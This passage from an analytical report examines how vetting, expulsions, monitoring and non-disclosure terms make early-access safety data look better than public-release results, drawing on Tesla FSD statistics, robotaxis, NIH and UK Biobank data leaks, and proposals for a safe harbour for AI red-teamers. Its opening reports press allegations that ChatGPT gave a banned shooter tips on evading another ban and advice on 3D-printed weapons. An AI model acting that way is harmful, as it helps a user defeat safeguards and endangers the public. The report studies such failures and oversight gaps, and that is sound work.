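The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary confirmed that the shooter used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary did not say when the shooter opened the account, but discussed the case as a failure to detect repeat offenders and promised to improve the system.

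Press reports have since made more serious allegations. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. It reported that the chatbot had offered tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, in November, of violent conversations in the months before the attack.

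If those reports are accurate and the conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI's software missed a user whose earlier account it had correctly flagged for the same kind of behaviour. Recognising the person would then have been more useful than judging the new conversations on their own, because reviewers could have read them alongside the ones that led to the first ban.

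## How screening and expulsion distort safety data

A developer that recorded every incident in its early-access program could still be misled about what would happen after open release. Careful people get through the admission screen more easily than careless ones, and suspension and expulsion then remove more of the careless people. Participants may behave better because they know the developer is watching, and some keep quiet about problems because they have signed a confidentiality agreement or want to keep their access. All four effects usually make the product look safer than it will be after open release, so they add up.

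### One product, five incident rates

Suppose 90% of the public would each cause one incident per 1,000 hours of using a product, and the other 10% would each cause ten. If everyone used it for the same number of hours, the average would be 1.9 incidents per 1,000 hours (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10).

In a hypothetical program, 90 of 100 applicants are careful and cause 1 incident each per 1,000 hours of use, while the other 10 are careless and cause 10 each. The developer admits all the careful applicants but only 2 of the careless ones, so participants average (90 + 20)/92 = 1.20 incidents per 1,000 hours. If it then expels one careless participant, the average falls to (90 + 10)/91 = 1.10. The developer could announce an 8% improvement although the product hasn't changed.

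To add the other two distortions, suppose that the remaining careless participant has half as many incidents while the developer is watching, and that participants report only three quarters of their incidents.

| Situation | Recorded incidents per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Whole public, with complete records | 1.90 |
| Developer admits a fifth of the careless group | 1.20 |
| Developer also expels half of those | 1.10 |
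| Remaining careless participant behaves better under observation | 1.04 |
| Participants report three quarters of incidents | 0.78 |

When the product is released openly, the rate returns to 1.9. That is a 73% rise if only screening and expulsions had lowered the earlier figure. If all four distortions had lowered it, the product would seem to have become 2.4 times as dangerous, and people might well blame the latest software update.

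Expulsion has a small effect here because the screen left few careless people to expel. If the developer had admitted everyone and then expelled half of the careless group, the rate would have fallen from 1.90 to 1.47.

The size of the distortion also depends on how much people differ. Tesla's Safety Score implies a 2.3-fold gap in risk between drivers who score 80 and those who score 100. If the careless group caused 2.3 times as many incidents as the careful one, open release would raise the incident rate by only 11% after the same screening and expulsions. People differ far more in deliberate misuse of an AI model, because most never attempt it and a few may account for nearly all of the harm.

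Monitoring can continue to improve users' behaviour after an early-access program opens to the public. Tesla describes the Safety Score as a way to give drivers feedback on their driving, and it kept its attention checks after it dropped the score requirement. The effect on behaviour is a real safety benefit while monitoring continues, but it distorts the safety data if the developer relaxes the monitoring and keeps quoting the old incident rate.

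### What reweighting can repair

If the developer knows which participants are careless, it can correct for the screen by reweighting, which means counting each group by its share of the public instead of its share of the program. Careless people are 2 of the 92 participants but 10% of the public. The developer measures a rate of 1 for careful participants and 10 for careless ones, then averages the two using the public's proportions. This gives the correct public rate of 1.9.

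The same calculation works after the expulsions if the expelled people were no worse than the careless people who stayed. That is doubtful, because developers try to expel the worst users.

Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. Suppose the program has 920 participants, 20 of them careless, and each uses the product for ten hours. If the careless group causes the expected two incidents in its 200 hours, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 1.2 to 36 incidents per 1,000 hours. Even if the developer knew the careful group's rate exactly, its estimate for the public would range from 1.0 to 4.5.

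Reweighting can't correct for kinds of user who were never admitted. If the developer turned away every careless applicant, the public rate would be 0.9 + 0.1x, where x is the unknown rate of the careless group. The developer couldn't tell from the program's data whether x was 1, which gives a public rate of 1.0, or 50, which gives 5.9. Admitting additional careful users wouldn't help. The developer would have to estimate x from another product or from laboratory tests, or admit a few randomly chosen rejected applicants under closer supervision.

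Developers also tend not to record the traits they would need to correct for screening. They can reweight their data by age or type of road, but not by recklessness, which no database records. Reweighting by age doesn't remove the bias, because 25-year-olds with perfect Safety Scores don't drive like the 25-year-olds whom the score kept out.

### Correcting Tesla's figures for roads and age

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for how far its cars travelled between crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Between July 2018 and March 2021, cars on Autopilot had on average 43% fewer such crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reweighted both groups to see how much of that difference came from the roads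 the cars used.

Tesla did not publish its mileage by road type, so Goodall used two outside sources. A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. A national study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars found about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall treated the faster roads as freeways and calculated what each group's crash rate would have been if 28% of its miles had been on freeways, as in the national study.

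For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, but the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5. Over the 11 quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage over manual driving from 43% to 10%, and after it Autopilot had the higher crash rate in two quarters.

Adjusting for age had a smaller effect, raising Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12%. In the national study, drivers under 25 crashed 2.3 times as often per mile as those aged 55 to 74. Goodall applied the same adjustment to Autopilot and manual driving, so it affects comparisons with the general public but not the comparison of Autopilot with manual driving.

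The age adjustment also shows how much reweighting can depend on outside data. The 0.7% who were under 25 were only about three people. Goodall took young drivers' crash risk from the national study, so he had to assume that crash risk differs between young and older Tesla owners as it does between young and older drivers in general.

He acknowledges that differences within a road type remain. For example, drivers often switch Autopilot off for riskier maneuvers, such as changing lanes or leaving a freeway. His data also end before Tesla opened FSD Beta to applicants with high scores, so they show how large such a correction can be but don't give FSD Beta's crash rate.

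In January 2023 Tesla revised all its past reports, saying it had found double counting and some crashes in which no restraint had deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) describes the changes to Autopilot's rate as modest. The larger change was to the baseline, where Tesla combined its previously separate manual rates for driving with and without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with the features and 102.2 without them, and the new combined rate was 101.6.

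An average that close to the higher figure would mean that Tesla owners did nearly all their manual driving without the safety features, yet automatic emergency braking turns itself on at the start of every drive. In 8 of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both rates it replaced, which is impossible for an average of the two. Tesla's reclassification of crashes may explain part of this. Goodall thinks some crashes with the features on may have dropped out of the data, but he could not establish what happened. Before the revision, manual driving with safety features had twice Autopilot's crash rate that quarter, while afterwards the only manual rate available was 4.7 times Autopilot's.

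### Newer comparisons for FSD

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) traced much of that figure to mismatched definitions. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national data on all crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used airbag crashes on both sides and found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes. He warned that this did not mean FSD was three times safer. For example, the average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more safety equipment.

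Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of the difference in equipment. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) uses figures that Tesla published in November 2025. On highways, cars using FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average US car, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, considers even the 1.8 figure unsound, partly because drivers tend to use FSD on easier miles.

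Tesla has since published the data needed to correct for road type. The table uses North American figures for January to October 2025 from Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators. Arterials are main through roads, and collectors are busy local streets.

| Road type | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, manual with active safety | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
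|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 4% | 11% |

Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, it would have had 48% fewer. This correction is much smaller than Goodall's. The 48% figure is based on 382 collisions in 1.9 billion miles, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

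Selection effects could explain some of the difference between FSD and manual driving. The FSD figures cover only cars with one version of Tesla's computer, Hardware 4, and Tesla does not describe a similar limit for the manual group. People who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't. They also choose when to switch it on, and Tesla could not control for weather, time of day, congestion or how complicated the driving was. When Tesla suspends an inattentive driver from FSD, that person's miles move into the manual group, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. This effect is probably small now, because suspensions last a week and are easy to avoid.

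Such differences could explain the whole 48% only if they made the manual miles nearly twice as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same class of road. That seems unlikely, though careful drivers in good weather could explain a fair part of the 48%. Any remaining benefit comes from the software and a supervising driver together.

Tesla describes its safety comparison more accurately to European regulators than to the public. It tells the regulators that the comparison may contain "potential selection effects" and does not estimate cause and effect. On its public safety page, it calls the same kind of comparison "statistically valid" and the improvement "clear and undeniable". *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, similarly treats Tesla's figures as indicative, not definitive, unless Tesla corrects for who uses the feature, where and when.

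Independent evidence on similar systems is less favourable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, examined crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars with partial automation and found little evidence that these systems prevented crashes (IIHS, 2024). The systems are older and simpler than FSD, so the result doesn't settle whether FSD prevents crashes.

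### Before and after November 2022

Tesla opened FSD Beta to every North American buyer in November 2022, which looks like a natural test of its driver screening. About 160,000 owners had access that September, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Rolls Out ‘Full Self Driving’ Beta* (2022). The following year, about 400,000 did, according to InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*. If the screening had been keeping out dangerous drivers, the crash rate should have risen.

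Tesla's reported crash rate with FSD engaged fell by about a third, from 0.31 crashes per million miles in 2022 to 0.21 in 2023 (Kane, 2024, *Tesla Reports Fewer Crashes, Incidents With Full Self-Driving In 2023 Vs. 2022*). Better software could have outweighed the arrival of less careful drivers, or Tesla's screening may never have selected drivers who supervised the system more safely.

But the roads changed too. Tesmanian reports that FSD Beta drove only on city streets until version 11.3, released in early 2023, added highways. If highways have half as many crashes per mile as other roads, as in Goodall's data, then raising the highway share of miles from zero to 64% would lower the crash rate from 0.31 to 0.21 with no change in the software or the drivers. The gap between highways and other roads is larger in Tesla's 2025 figures for manual driving, so a 45% share would produce the same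 drop. FSD's highway share on Hardware 4 cars was 68% in 2024. The share was probably lower in 2023, because cars used the older software for part of that year, but the change of roads could account for most or all of the fall in the crash rate.

The yearly figures also mix screened and unscreened drivers. Tesla lowered and then abolished the minimum score during 2022, so the 2022 figure includes people the original rule would have kept out. The 2023 figure presumably still includes most of the screened drivers.

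NHTSA's crash counts seem to suggest the opposite, but they cannot show whether FSD Beta became more or less dangerous per mile. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 15 FSD Beta crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, and 60 in the following year, one of them fatal. Investigators gathered the two sets differently, taking the second from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. The program also grew several times over, and the counts do not include mileage.

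Even the number of crashes is uncertain. A car can send Tesla crash data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about this way. Tesla mostly receives such data only when an airbag or a similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

A better test would compare drivers admitted for their scores with drivers admitted after November 2022, on the same software version and the same kinds of road. Tesla could presumably link scores, admission dates and crashes through each car's identification number. But it keeps its underlying crash data secret, according to Reuters, so nobody outside the company can do this analysis.

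### Testers who agreed to share selectively

When the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver corrects it in time, sensors usually miss it, so a regulator depends heavily on what drivers choose to report. Tesla's first FSD Beta customers, about 2,000 people, had signed a non-disclosure agreement. In it, Tesla encouraged them to share their experiences but asked them to do so selectively, because some critics wanted the company to fail, according to Claims Journal.

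On 12 October 2021, NHTSA ordered Tesla to hand over copies of any such agreements with customers and employees, after seeing reports that the terms discouraged people from portraying FSD negatively or discussing it with certain people. NHTSA (2021) called any agreement that might dissuade participants from reporting safety concerns to the agency "unacceptable", and said that limits on public posts also reduced the safety information it received. Tesla had to reply under oath by 1 November or face a fine of up to $22,992 a day. In a separate letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how it chose which additional customers to admit.

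Tesla had already dropped the terms. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021) reported that the agreement was missing from version 10.2 of the software and that Musk appeared to confirm its removal on 11 October, the day before the order. The technology site Motherboard had revealed the agreement in September, and Musk responded that he didn't know why Tesla required it. The press coverage probably influenced the change more than the order did.

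Jalopnik also noted that testers had widely ignored the agreement. Videos of the software failing were easy to find, and Tesla had not had them taken down. The terms seem to have done little to hide the software's faults from the public. Their effect on private complaints to NHTSA is much harder to judge, because there is no record of complaints that worried testers decided not to send.

Testers still had other reasons to keep quiet after Tesla removed the agreement. The company could withdraw access to a feature that had cost some owners as much as $10,000. Many of the early testers were enthusiasts, and participants could tell, even without a contract, that Tesla would prefer flattering videos.

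### When the participants are passengers

Robotaxi passengers don't drive, so admitting only careful or friendly ones can do little to lower the crash rate, but it can still distort reviews and complaints. A company that invites its admirers and discourages embarrassing posts will get a better public reception without making its cars safer.

The crash rate can still reflect a favourable choice of roads and supervisors. When Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it had mapped a limited zone in advance and had human monitors in the cars and at remote stations, according to Reuters. Nearly a year later, it still had only about 50 cars there.

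Even under these conditions, the cars had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true Robotaxi rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The fourfold gap may overstate the danger, because companies must report every known crash of an automated car to NHTSA, whereas Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers includes only collisions hard enough to almost set off an airbag.

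Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has stronger evidence. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the company's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Nobody in these cars was supervising the software, so choosing attentive supervisors cannot explain the result. However, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles is not enough for a fair comparison if the human drivers in the benchmark face different roads and conditions.

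Companies also decide what to publish. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so researchers cannot calculate meaningful rates for the others. A company with a poor safety record has the least reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published rates may be better than the industry's average.

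### What a preview says about public misuse

Project Glasswing admitted large companies and maintainers of critical software. Anthropic can learn from their use of Mythos how often its classifiers flag legitimate security work, but that use is poor evidence of how often the public would misuse the model.

Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would use a model for serious crime. A random group of 5,000 people would have a 61% chance of including no such person. If vetting kept out nine in ten would-be criminals, the chance would rise to 95%. The developer should therefore expect a clean record, even though releasing the model to a million people would give it to about 100 would-be criminals. Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Mythos is reassuring about the people it admitted, but that result would have been likely even if a public release would lead to serious crime.

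Reweighting cannot fix this, because such a preview has no criminal gangs among its users to weight more heavily. A bank employee who misuses the model is a poor substitute, since that person has a salary to lose and works near a security team who could catch them. Records of misuse on public models do include criminals, but those models are weaker, and a more capable model may attract different people.

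The preview provides evidence about what criminals could do. If security teams use the model to find serious flaws in well-tested software, a skilled attacker with the same access could probably find similar ones. This gives the developer a good idea of the possible damage, but not of how many people would try to cause it.

### Faults and lower bounds

A biased trial can still expose faults in the product. A car that handles intersections badly will do so whatever its driver's record, and an attentive driver is more likely to notice. NHTSA did not need an unbiased crash rate to establish faults in Tesla's FSD Beta. In February 2023, under pressure from the regulator, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software because it could misbehave around intersections and did not always follow speed limits, as Fortune (2023) reported.

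Careful participants prevent crashes, which makes crashes a poor way to find such faults. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. None of those near misses would appear in a count of airbag deployments. A developer with a well-screened group should therefore pay particular attention to how often participants have to step in, and why.

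The incident rate can also serve as a lower bound on the public rate. In the worked example, the most distorted figure was 0.78 incidents per 1,000 hours, and the public rate was higher. If a program with selected, monitored participants already has an unacceptable rate, the developer has good reason to delay the release, even without knowing how much higher the public rate would be. A low rate is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

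The incident rate in an early-access program is a minimum for the public rate only if participants use the same version of the product and take no more risks with it than the public would. Testers sometimes take more risks. Someone filming FSD Beta for an audience may seek out the most difficult junction in town, and a red-teamer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. A program with many such testers could record more incidents per hour than the public would, so the developer needs to separate deliberate tests from ordinary use before treating the rate as a minimum.

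## Research access: vetted scientists, leaks and independent testing

Developers admit researchers partly to do things that other participants are not allowed to do. A scientist who studies jailbreaks may send a model the same series of forbidden requests as a criminal, so their logs could look almost identical. The clearest difference is that the scientist later reports the weakness instead of exploiting it. Because the developer sees only the requests, it has to either approve people for this work beforehand or flag them first and then check whether their explanations are true.

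### What OpenAI grants to researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of credit to spend on its models within 12 months. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, according to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI lists misuse and red-teaming among the subjects it wants them to study.

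The program subsidises this research, but recipients must still follow OpenAI's usual policies, so a grant to study how people could misuse a model doesn't permit anyone to misuse it, even as an experiment. The credits work only on models that are already public. If OpenAI suspends a researcher by mistake, they have to appeal through its help centre. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and may take four weeks after a decision to issue the credits, so someone who just misses a review could wait about four months. By then OpenAI may have replaced the model they wanted to test.

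In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which still refers to GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses and does not ask to approve papers before publication. It asks researchers to report safety or security problems immediately, and says it may act to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. These terms are far more open than those for Tesla's first FSD Beta customers, who agreed to share selectively. But researchers who apply for a subsidy hear back only if OpenAI selects them.

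In December 2024, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to test models before release, starting with o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and barred them from sharing their access or training other models on the outputs. OpenAI could read their prompts to enforce the terms and withdraw features without notice. A researcher whose early results embarrassed the company would have had no contractual protection against losing access halfway through a study. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the clause this way, but researchers planning critical work had to consider that it could.

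OpenAI's newer program, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is instead meant to help people use AI in their scientific work by offering model access, training and support, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven companies and found some form of researcher access program at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, but none at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Researchers often wanted more than these programs offered, such as a version of the model from before its safety training, or one that stayed the same throughout a study.

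### Copies that a ban cannot reach

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make up the trained model), approving applicants case by case. Within days, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Applicants whom Meta rejected could then get the model anyway, and expelling whoever leaked the files would not have removed that person's copy.

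The threat of expulsion may deter a scientist from leaking, particularly one who expects to need the developer's next model. It deters less if the developer cannot work out who was responsible. When every recipient gets an identical file, the developer cannot tell from a leaked copy whose it was.

Genetic and health databases have been giving approved scientists copies of sensitive data for much longer. Some of them have published what went wrong.

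### Violations at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps a database called dbGaP, which links research volunteers' genetic data to their health information. Scientists tell a committee what they want to study, and those it approves can download the data. By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, or 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

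NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case. The table sorts them by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Fixed-term suspensions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by NIH or by the scientists who supplied the data | 20 | 0 | – |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 | 7 | 3 or 6 months |
| Careless sharing or storage | 5 | 4 | 1 to 6 months |
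| Publishing or presenting results too early | 4 | 3 | 6 months |
| Other | 2 | 0 | – |

About half of the violations were not the fault of the people NIH had admitted. In one case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. Users and their institutions caused 18 violations, or one for every 2,350 approved requests. NIH suspended the user in 14 of those cases and expelled nobody permanently.

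At least three of the suspended scientists had reported themselves. One had put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. The scientist told NIH within 24 hours of finding out, as the rules require, and lost access for six months. The program depends on scientists to report their own violations, and such penalties may discourage them from doing so.

NIH seems to have become more lenient since then. In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, lists 40 confirmed violations from July 2018 to May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite a database in a publication. The rest included seven studies that went beyond the approved request and seven security breaches, such as a compromised server. NIH imposed penalties in eight cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often did not penalize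 people who reported a violation themselves and quickly corrected it.

The recorded violation rate also fell. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78% of them. If that year was typical, NIH recorded roughly one violation for every 5,000 approvals. That would be about a fifth of the earlier rate, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same databases. Scientists may have become more careful, or NIH may have been catching a smaller share of violations as requests increased.

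NIH cannot tell which, because it does little to look for violations that nobody reports. It learned of these 40 from annual renewal requests, final project reports, the scientists themselves and whistleblowers. According to GAO, NIH checks whether scientists encrypt the data or restrict access to their servers only when it has reason to suspect an incident.

In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries. Those countries accounted for about 7% of requests in 2023 but none of the 40 violations. At the average rate, they would have had about three, so having none is only weak evidence that their scientists were more careful. NIH's reasons included the work of checking these applicants and doubts about a few applicants' identities.

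One NIH-funded program, All of Us, supervises its users much more closely. Scientists must analyse its data on a cloud platform that automatically alerts staff if someone moves a large amount, and the program carries out random audits. UK Biobank had also moved most of its researchers to a cloud platform before its data appeared for sale in 2026.

### UK Biobank's accidental leaks

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. It vets the institutions and scientists who apply, and removes names and other direct identifiers before sharing the data. From 2012 to 2024, approved scientists could download most of this data to their own systems.

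Journals often require scientists to post the computer code behind their results, and a small proportion of those using UK Biobank accidentally posted volunteers' data along with it. UK Biobank first detected this in 2022, according to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), which its chief executive wrote after an investigation by the Guardian. One of the exposed datasets contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people (Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*).

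Collins told volunteers there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. The Guardian had matched one volunteer to her data, but it used details she had provided. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) accuse the organisation of playing down the exposure, because such data can often be used to identify people. They also say UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices.

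UK Biobank now searches code-sharing sites daily. Since 30 April 2026, researchers must also check new code with UK Biobank's software before posting it on GitHub. Researchers who break the rules risk a permanent ban under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. The software is probably more useful than the threat of a ban, since these leaks were accidents and the threat can't deter scientists who don't notice the data in their code.

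### Data for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that looked relevant, according to the oversight committee's account, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual volunteers' records. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all of them, and an independent expert concluded that it might never have known without the tip.

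Staff traced the data by comparing samples and screenshots with UK Biobank's records of what each project had received. In two cases, the hospitals involved said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital, and the other a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital.

The remaining case was still unexplained in June. A screenshot in the listing matched data from a project involving two other hospitals, but the dataset the seller provided had gone to a different project. UK Biobank banned both hospitals anyway and said it might reconsider when the investigation ended. The ban may have been a sensible precaution, but the hospitals lost access before anyone had established what they had done.

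The platform should have stopped anyone from removing the data. UK Biobank had blocked downloads of the files it supplied, but scientists still needed to download their results, and no system checked these results first. Someone could alter a table of volunteers' records and download it as if it were a research result. UK Biobank was already buying an automated checking system, due in 2027, and estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff.

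AI developers could face the same problem if they ran researchers' analysis tools for them, as Shevlane suggests, because the results might contain parts of the model.

Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank then closed the platform to everyone at the British government's request and told 28,582 researchers by email. Most of them had presumably done nothing wrong, but some lost running analyses or feared missing thesis deadlines. UK Biobank expected to reopen the platform in early May. In mid-November it was still planning a phased reopening, with stricter checks on researchers and institutions and more active monitoring, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

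The bans and the closure did not affect data that scientists had already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted it. UK Biobank can verify deletion only through an audit, which the contract allows. The threat of a ban may persuade an institution that wants more data to delete what it has, but it has little effect on one that has finished its research.

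In March, Collins had assured volunteers that "we have done everything that we should". In June, the chair of UK Biobank's oversight committee apologised that the organisation had been too slow to police researchers' use of the data. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the April incident that vetting people before they get access is not enough and oversight must continue afterwards. That seems right, but UK Biobank already required annual reports and searched code-sharing sites every day. Neither measure would stop someone from using a colleague's account or downloading volunteers' records as if they were results.

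### Researchers who lost their accounts

People who test AI models from outside are often ordinary customers without special permission. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom do such work themselves, know of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' identities.

The case the paper does describe involves one of its authors, the artist Reid Southen. He had found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. Bans on credit cards and email addresses, which help stop abusers from returning, make it just as hard for a critic to open a new account. Southen might also have struggled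 to get in through a research program like OpenAI's, which requires an affiliation.

Longpre and colleagues report that fear of losing an account affects what researchers study. Many need the same account for the rest of their work, so they may choose milder tests, such as text attacks instead of offensive images. Others discuss their findings only with close contacts. Many test Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without risking a ban. As a result, closely monitored models may get less outside scrutiny than models that researchers can run privately.

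This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and it does not show how often researchers are suspended or deterred. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided not to do safety research at all. They note that these people may have been the most strongly deterred. They also say OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so researchers may have feared bans more than they needed to.

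Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a company can sue someone for using a computer without authorisation or for getting around technical protections. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. The paper's examples of legal action come mostly from older security research and social media, so the legal threat to AI testers was less well established than the risk of suspension.

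### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not damage systems or deliberately use other people's data. They could try to make the model produce anything its usage policy forbids. Most existing protections did not allow this, as they covered traditional security problems such as breaking into someone's account. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even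 when the researcher was criticising them.

A company's promise could not protect researchers from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to make a model produce certain kinds of images, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance or protection for tests that involve such images.

### Keeping attackers out

Developers have good reason to fear that attackers would claim the protection meant for researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

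This problem matters less for the legal promise, because a court can look at what someone did with their findings. A thief who sold a working exploit could not meet the promise's conditions. Developers often have to make decisions about accounts much sooner, before there is any such conduct to judge.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public body could vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse and would get its own API keys, so the developer could trace its use of the model. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. If a developer won't share control over admission, Longpre and colleagues propose a transparent appeals process for suspended researchers, ideally with independent reviewers.

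Suppose a service has 100 attackers and 200 honest testers, and its software flags 90% of each group. If the developer restored every account whose owner claimed to be a researcher, it could let 90 attackers back in along with 180 testers. If it protected only people who had registered beforehand, and vetting stopped 95% of the attackers who tried to register, at most five attackers would be protected. Advance registration makes lying much harder, but it excludes people like Southen unless some organisation will vouch for them.

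UK Biobank's experience suggests that delegated vetting needs further safeguards. It relied on approved institutions to control who used its data, and at two hospitals unregistered people got in through colleagues' accounts. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring security keys and by continuing to monitor researchers' accounts, even after promising not to ban them for the kind of test they had registered. Someone with a stolen account might still get a dangerous answer before anyone noticed, so the developer may need tighter limits on research into subjects such as biological weapons.

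Outside vetting also adds little independence if the developer chooses the vetting organisations. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could pick very few partners or leave out its critics.

### What OpenAI has adopted

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI adopted part of the proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities this covered.

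OpenAI has done much less to protect researchers from suspension. When it reopened the Researcher Access Program in February 2025, it held researchers to its usual policies and told those who were suspended to appeal through the help centre. It did not promise independent review of applications or appeals.

The trusted-access programs of 2026 resemble advance registration, but OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whom to approve, and they designed these programs mainly for people who test other software. An independent researcher who wanted to study how easily criminals could misuse GPT-5.6-Cyber would need access to Daybreak Red, which is closed to individual applicants. The researcher would first have to find an organisation that OpenAI was willing to admit.

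## Notice, reasons and appeal for people who are removed

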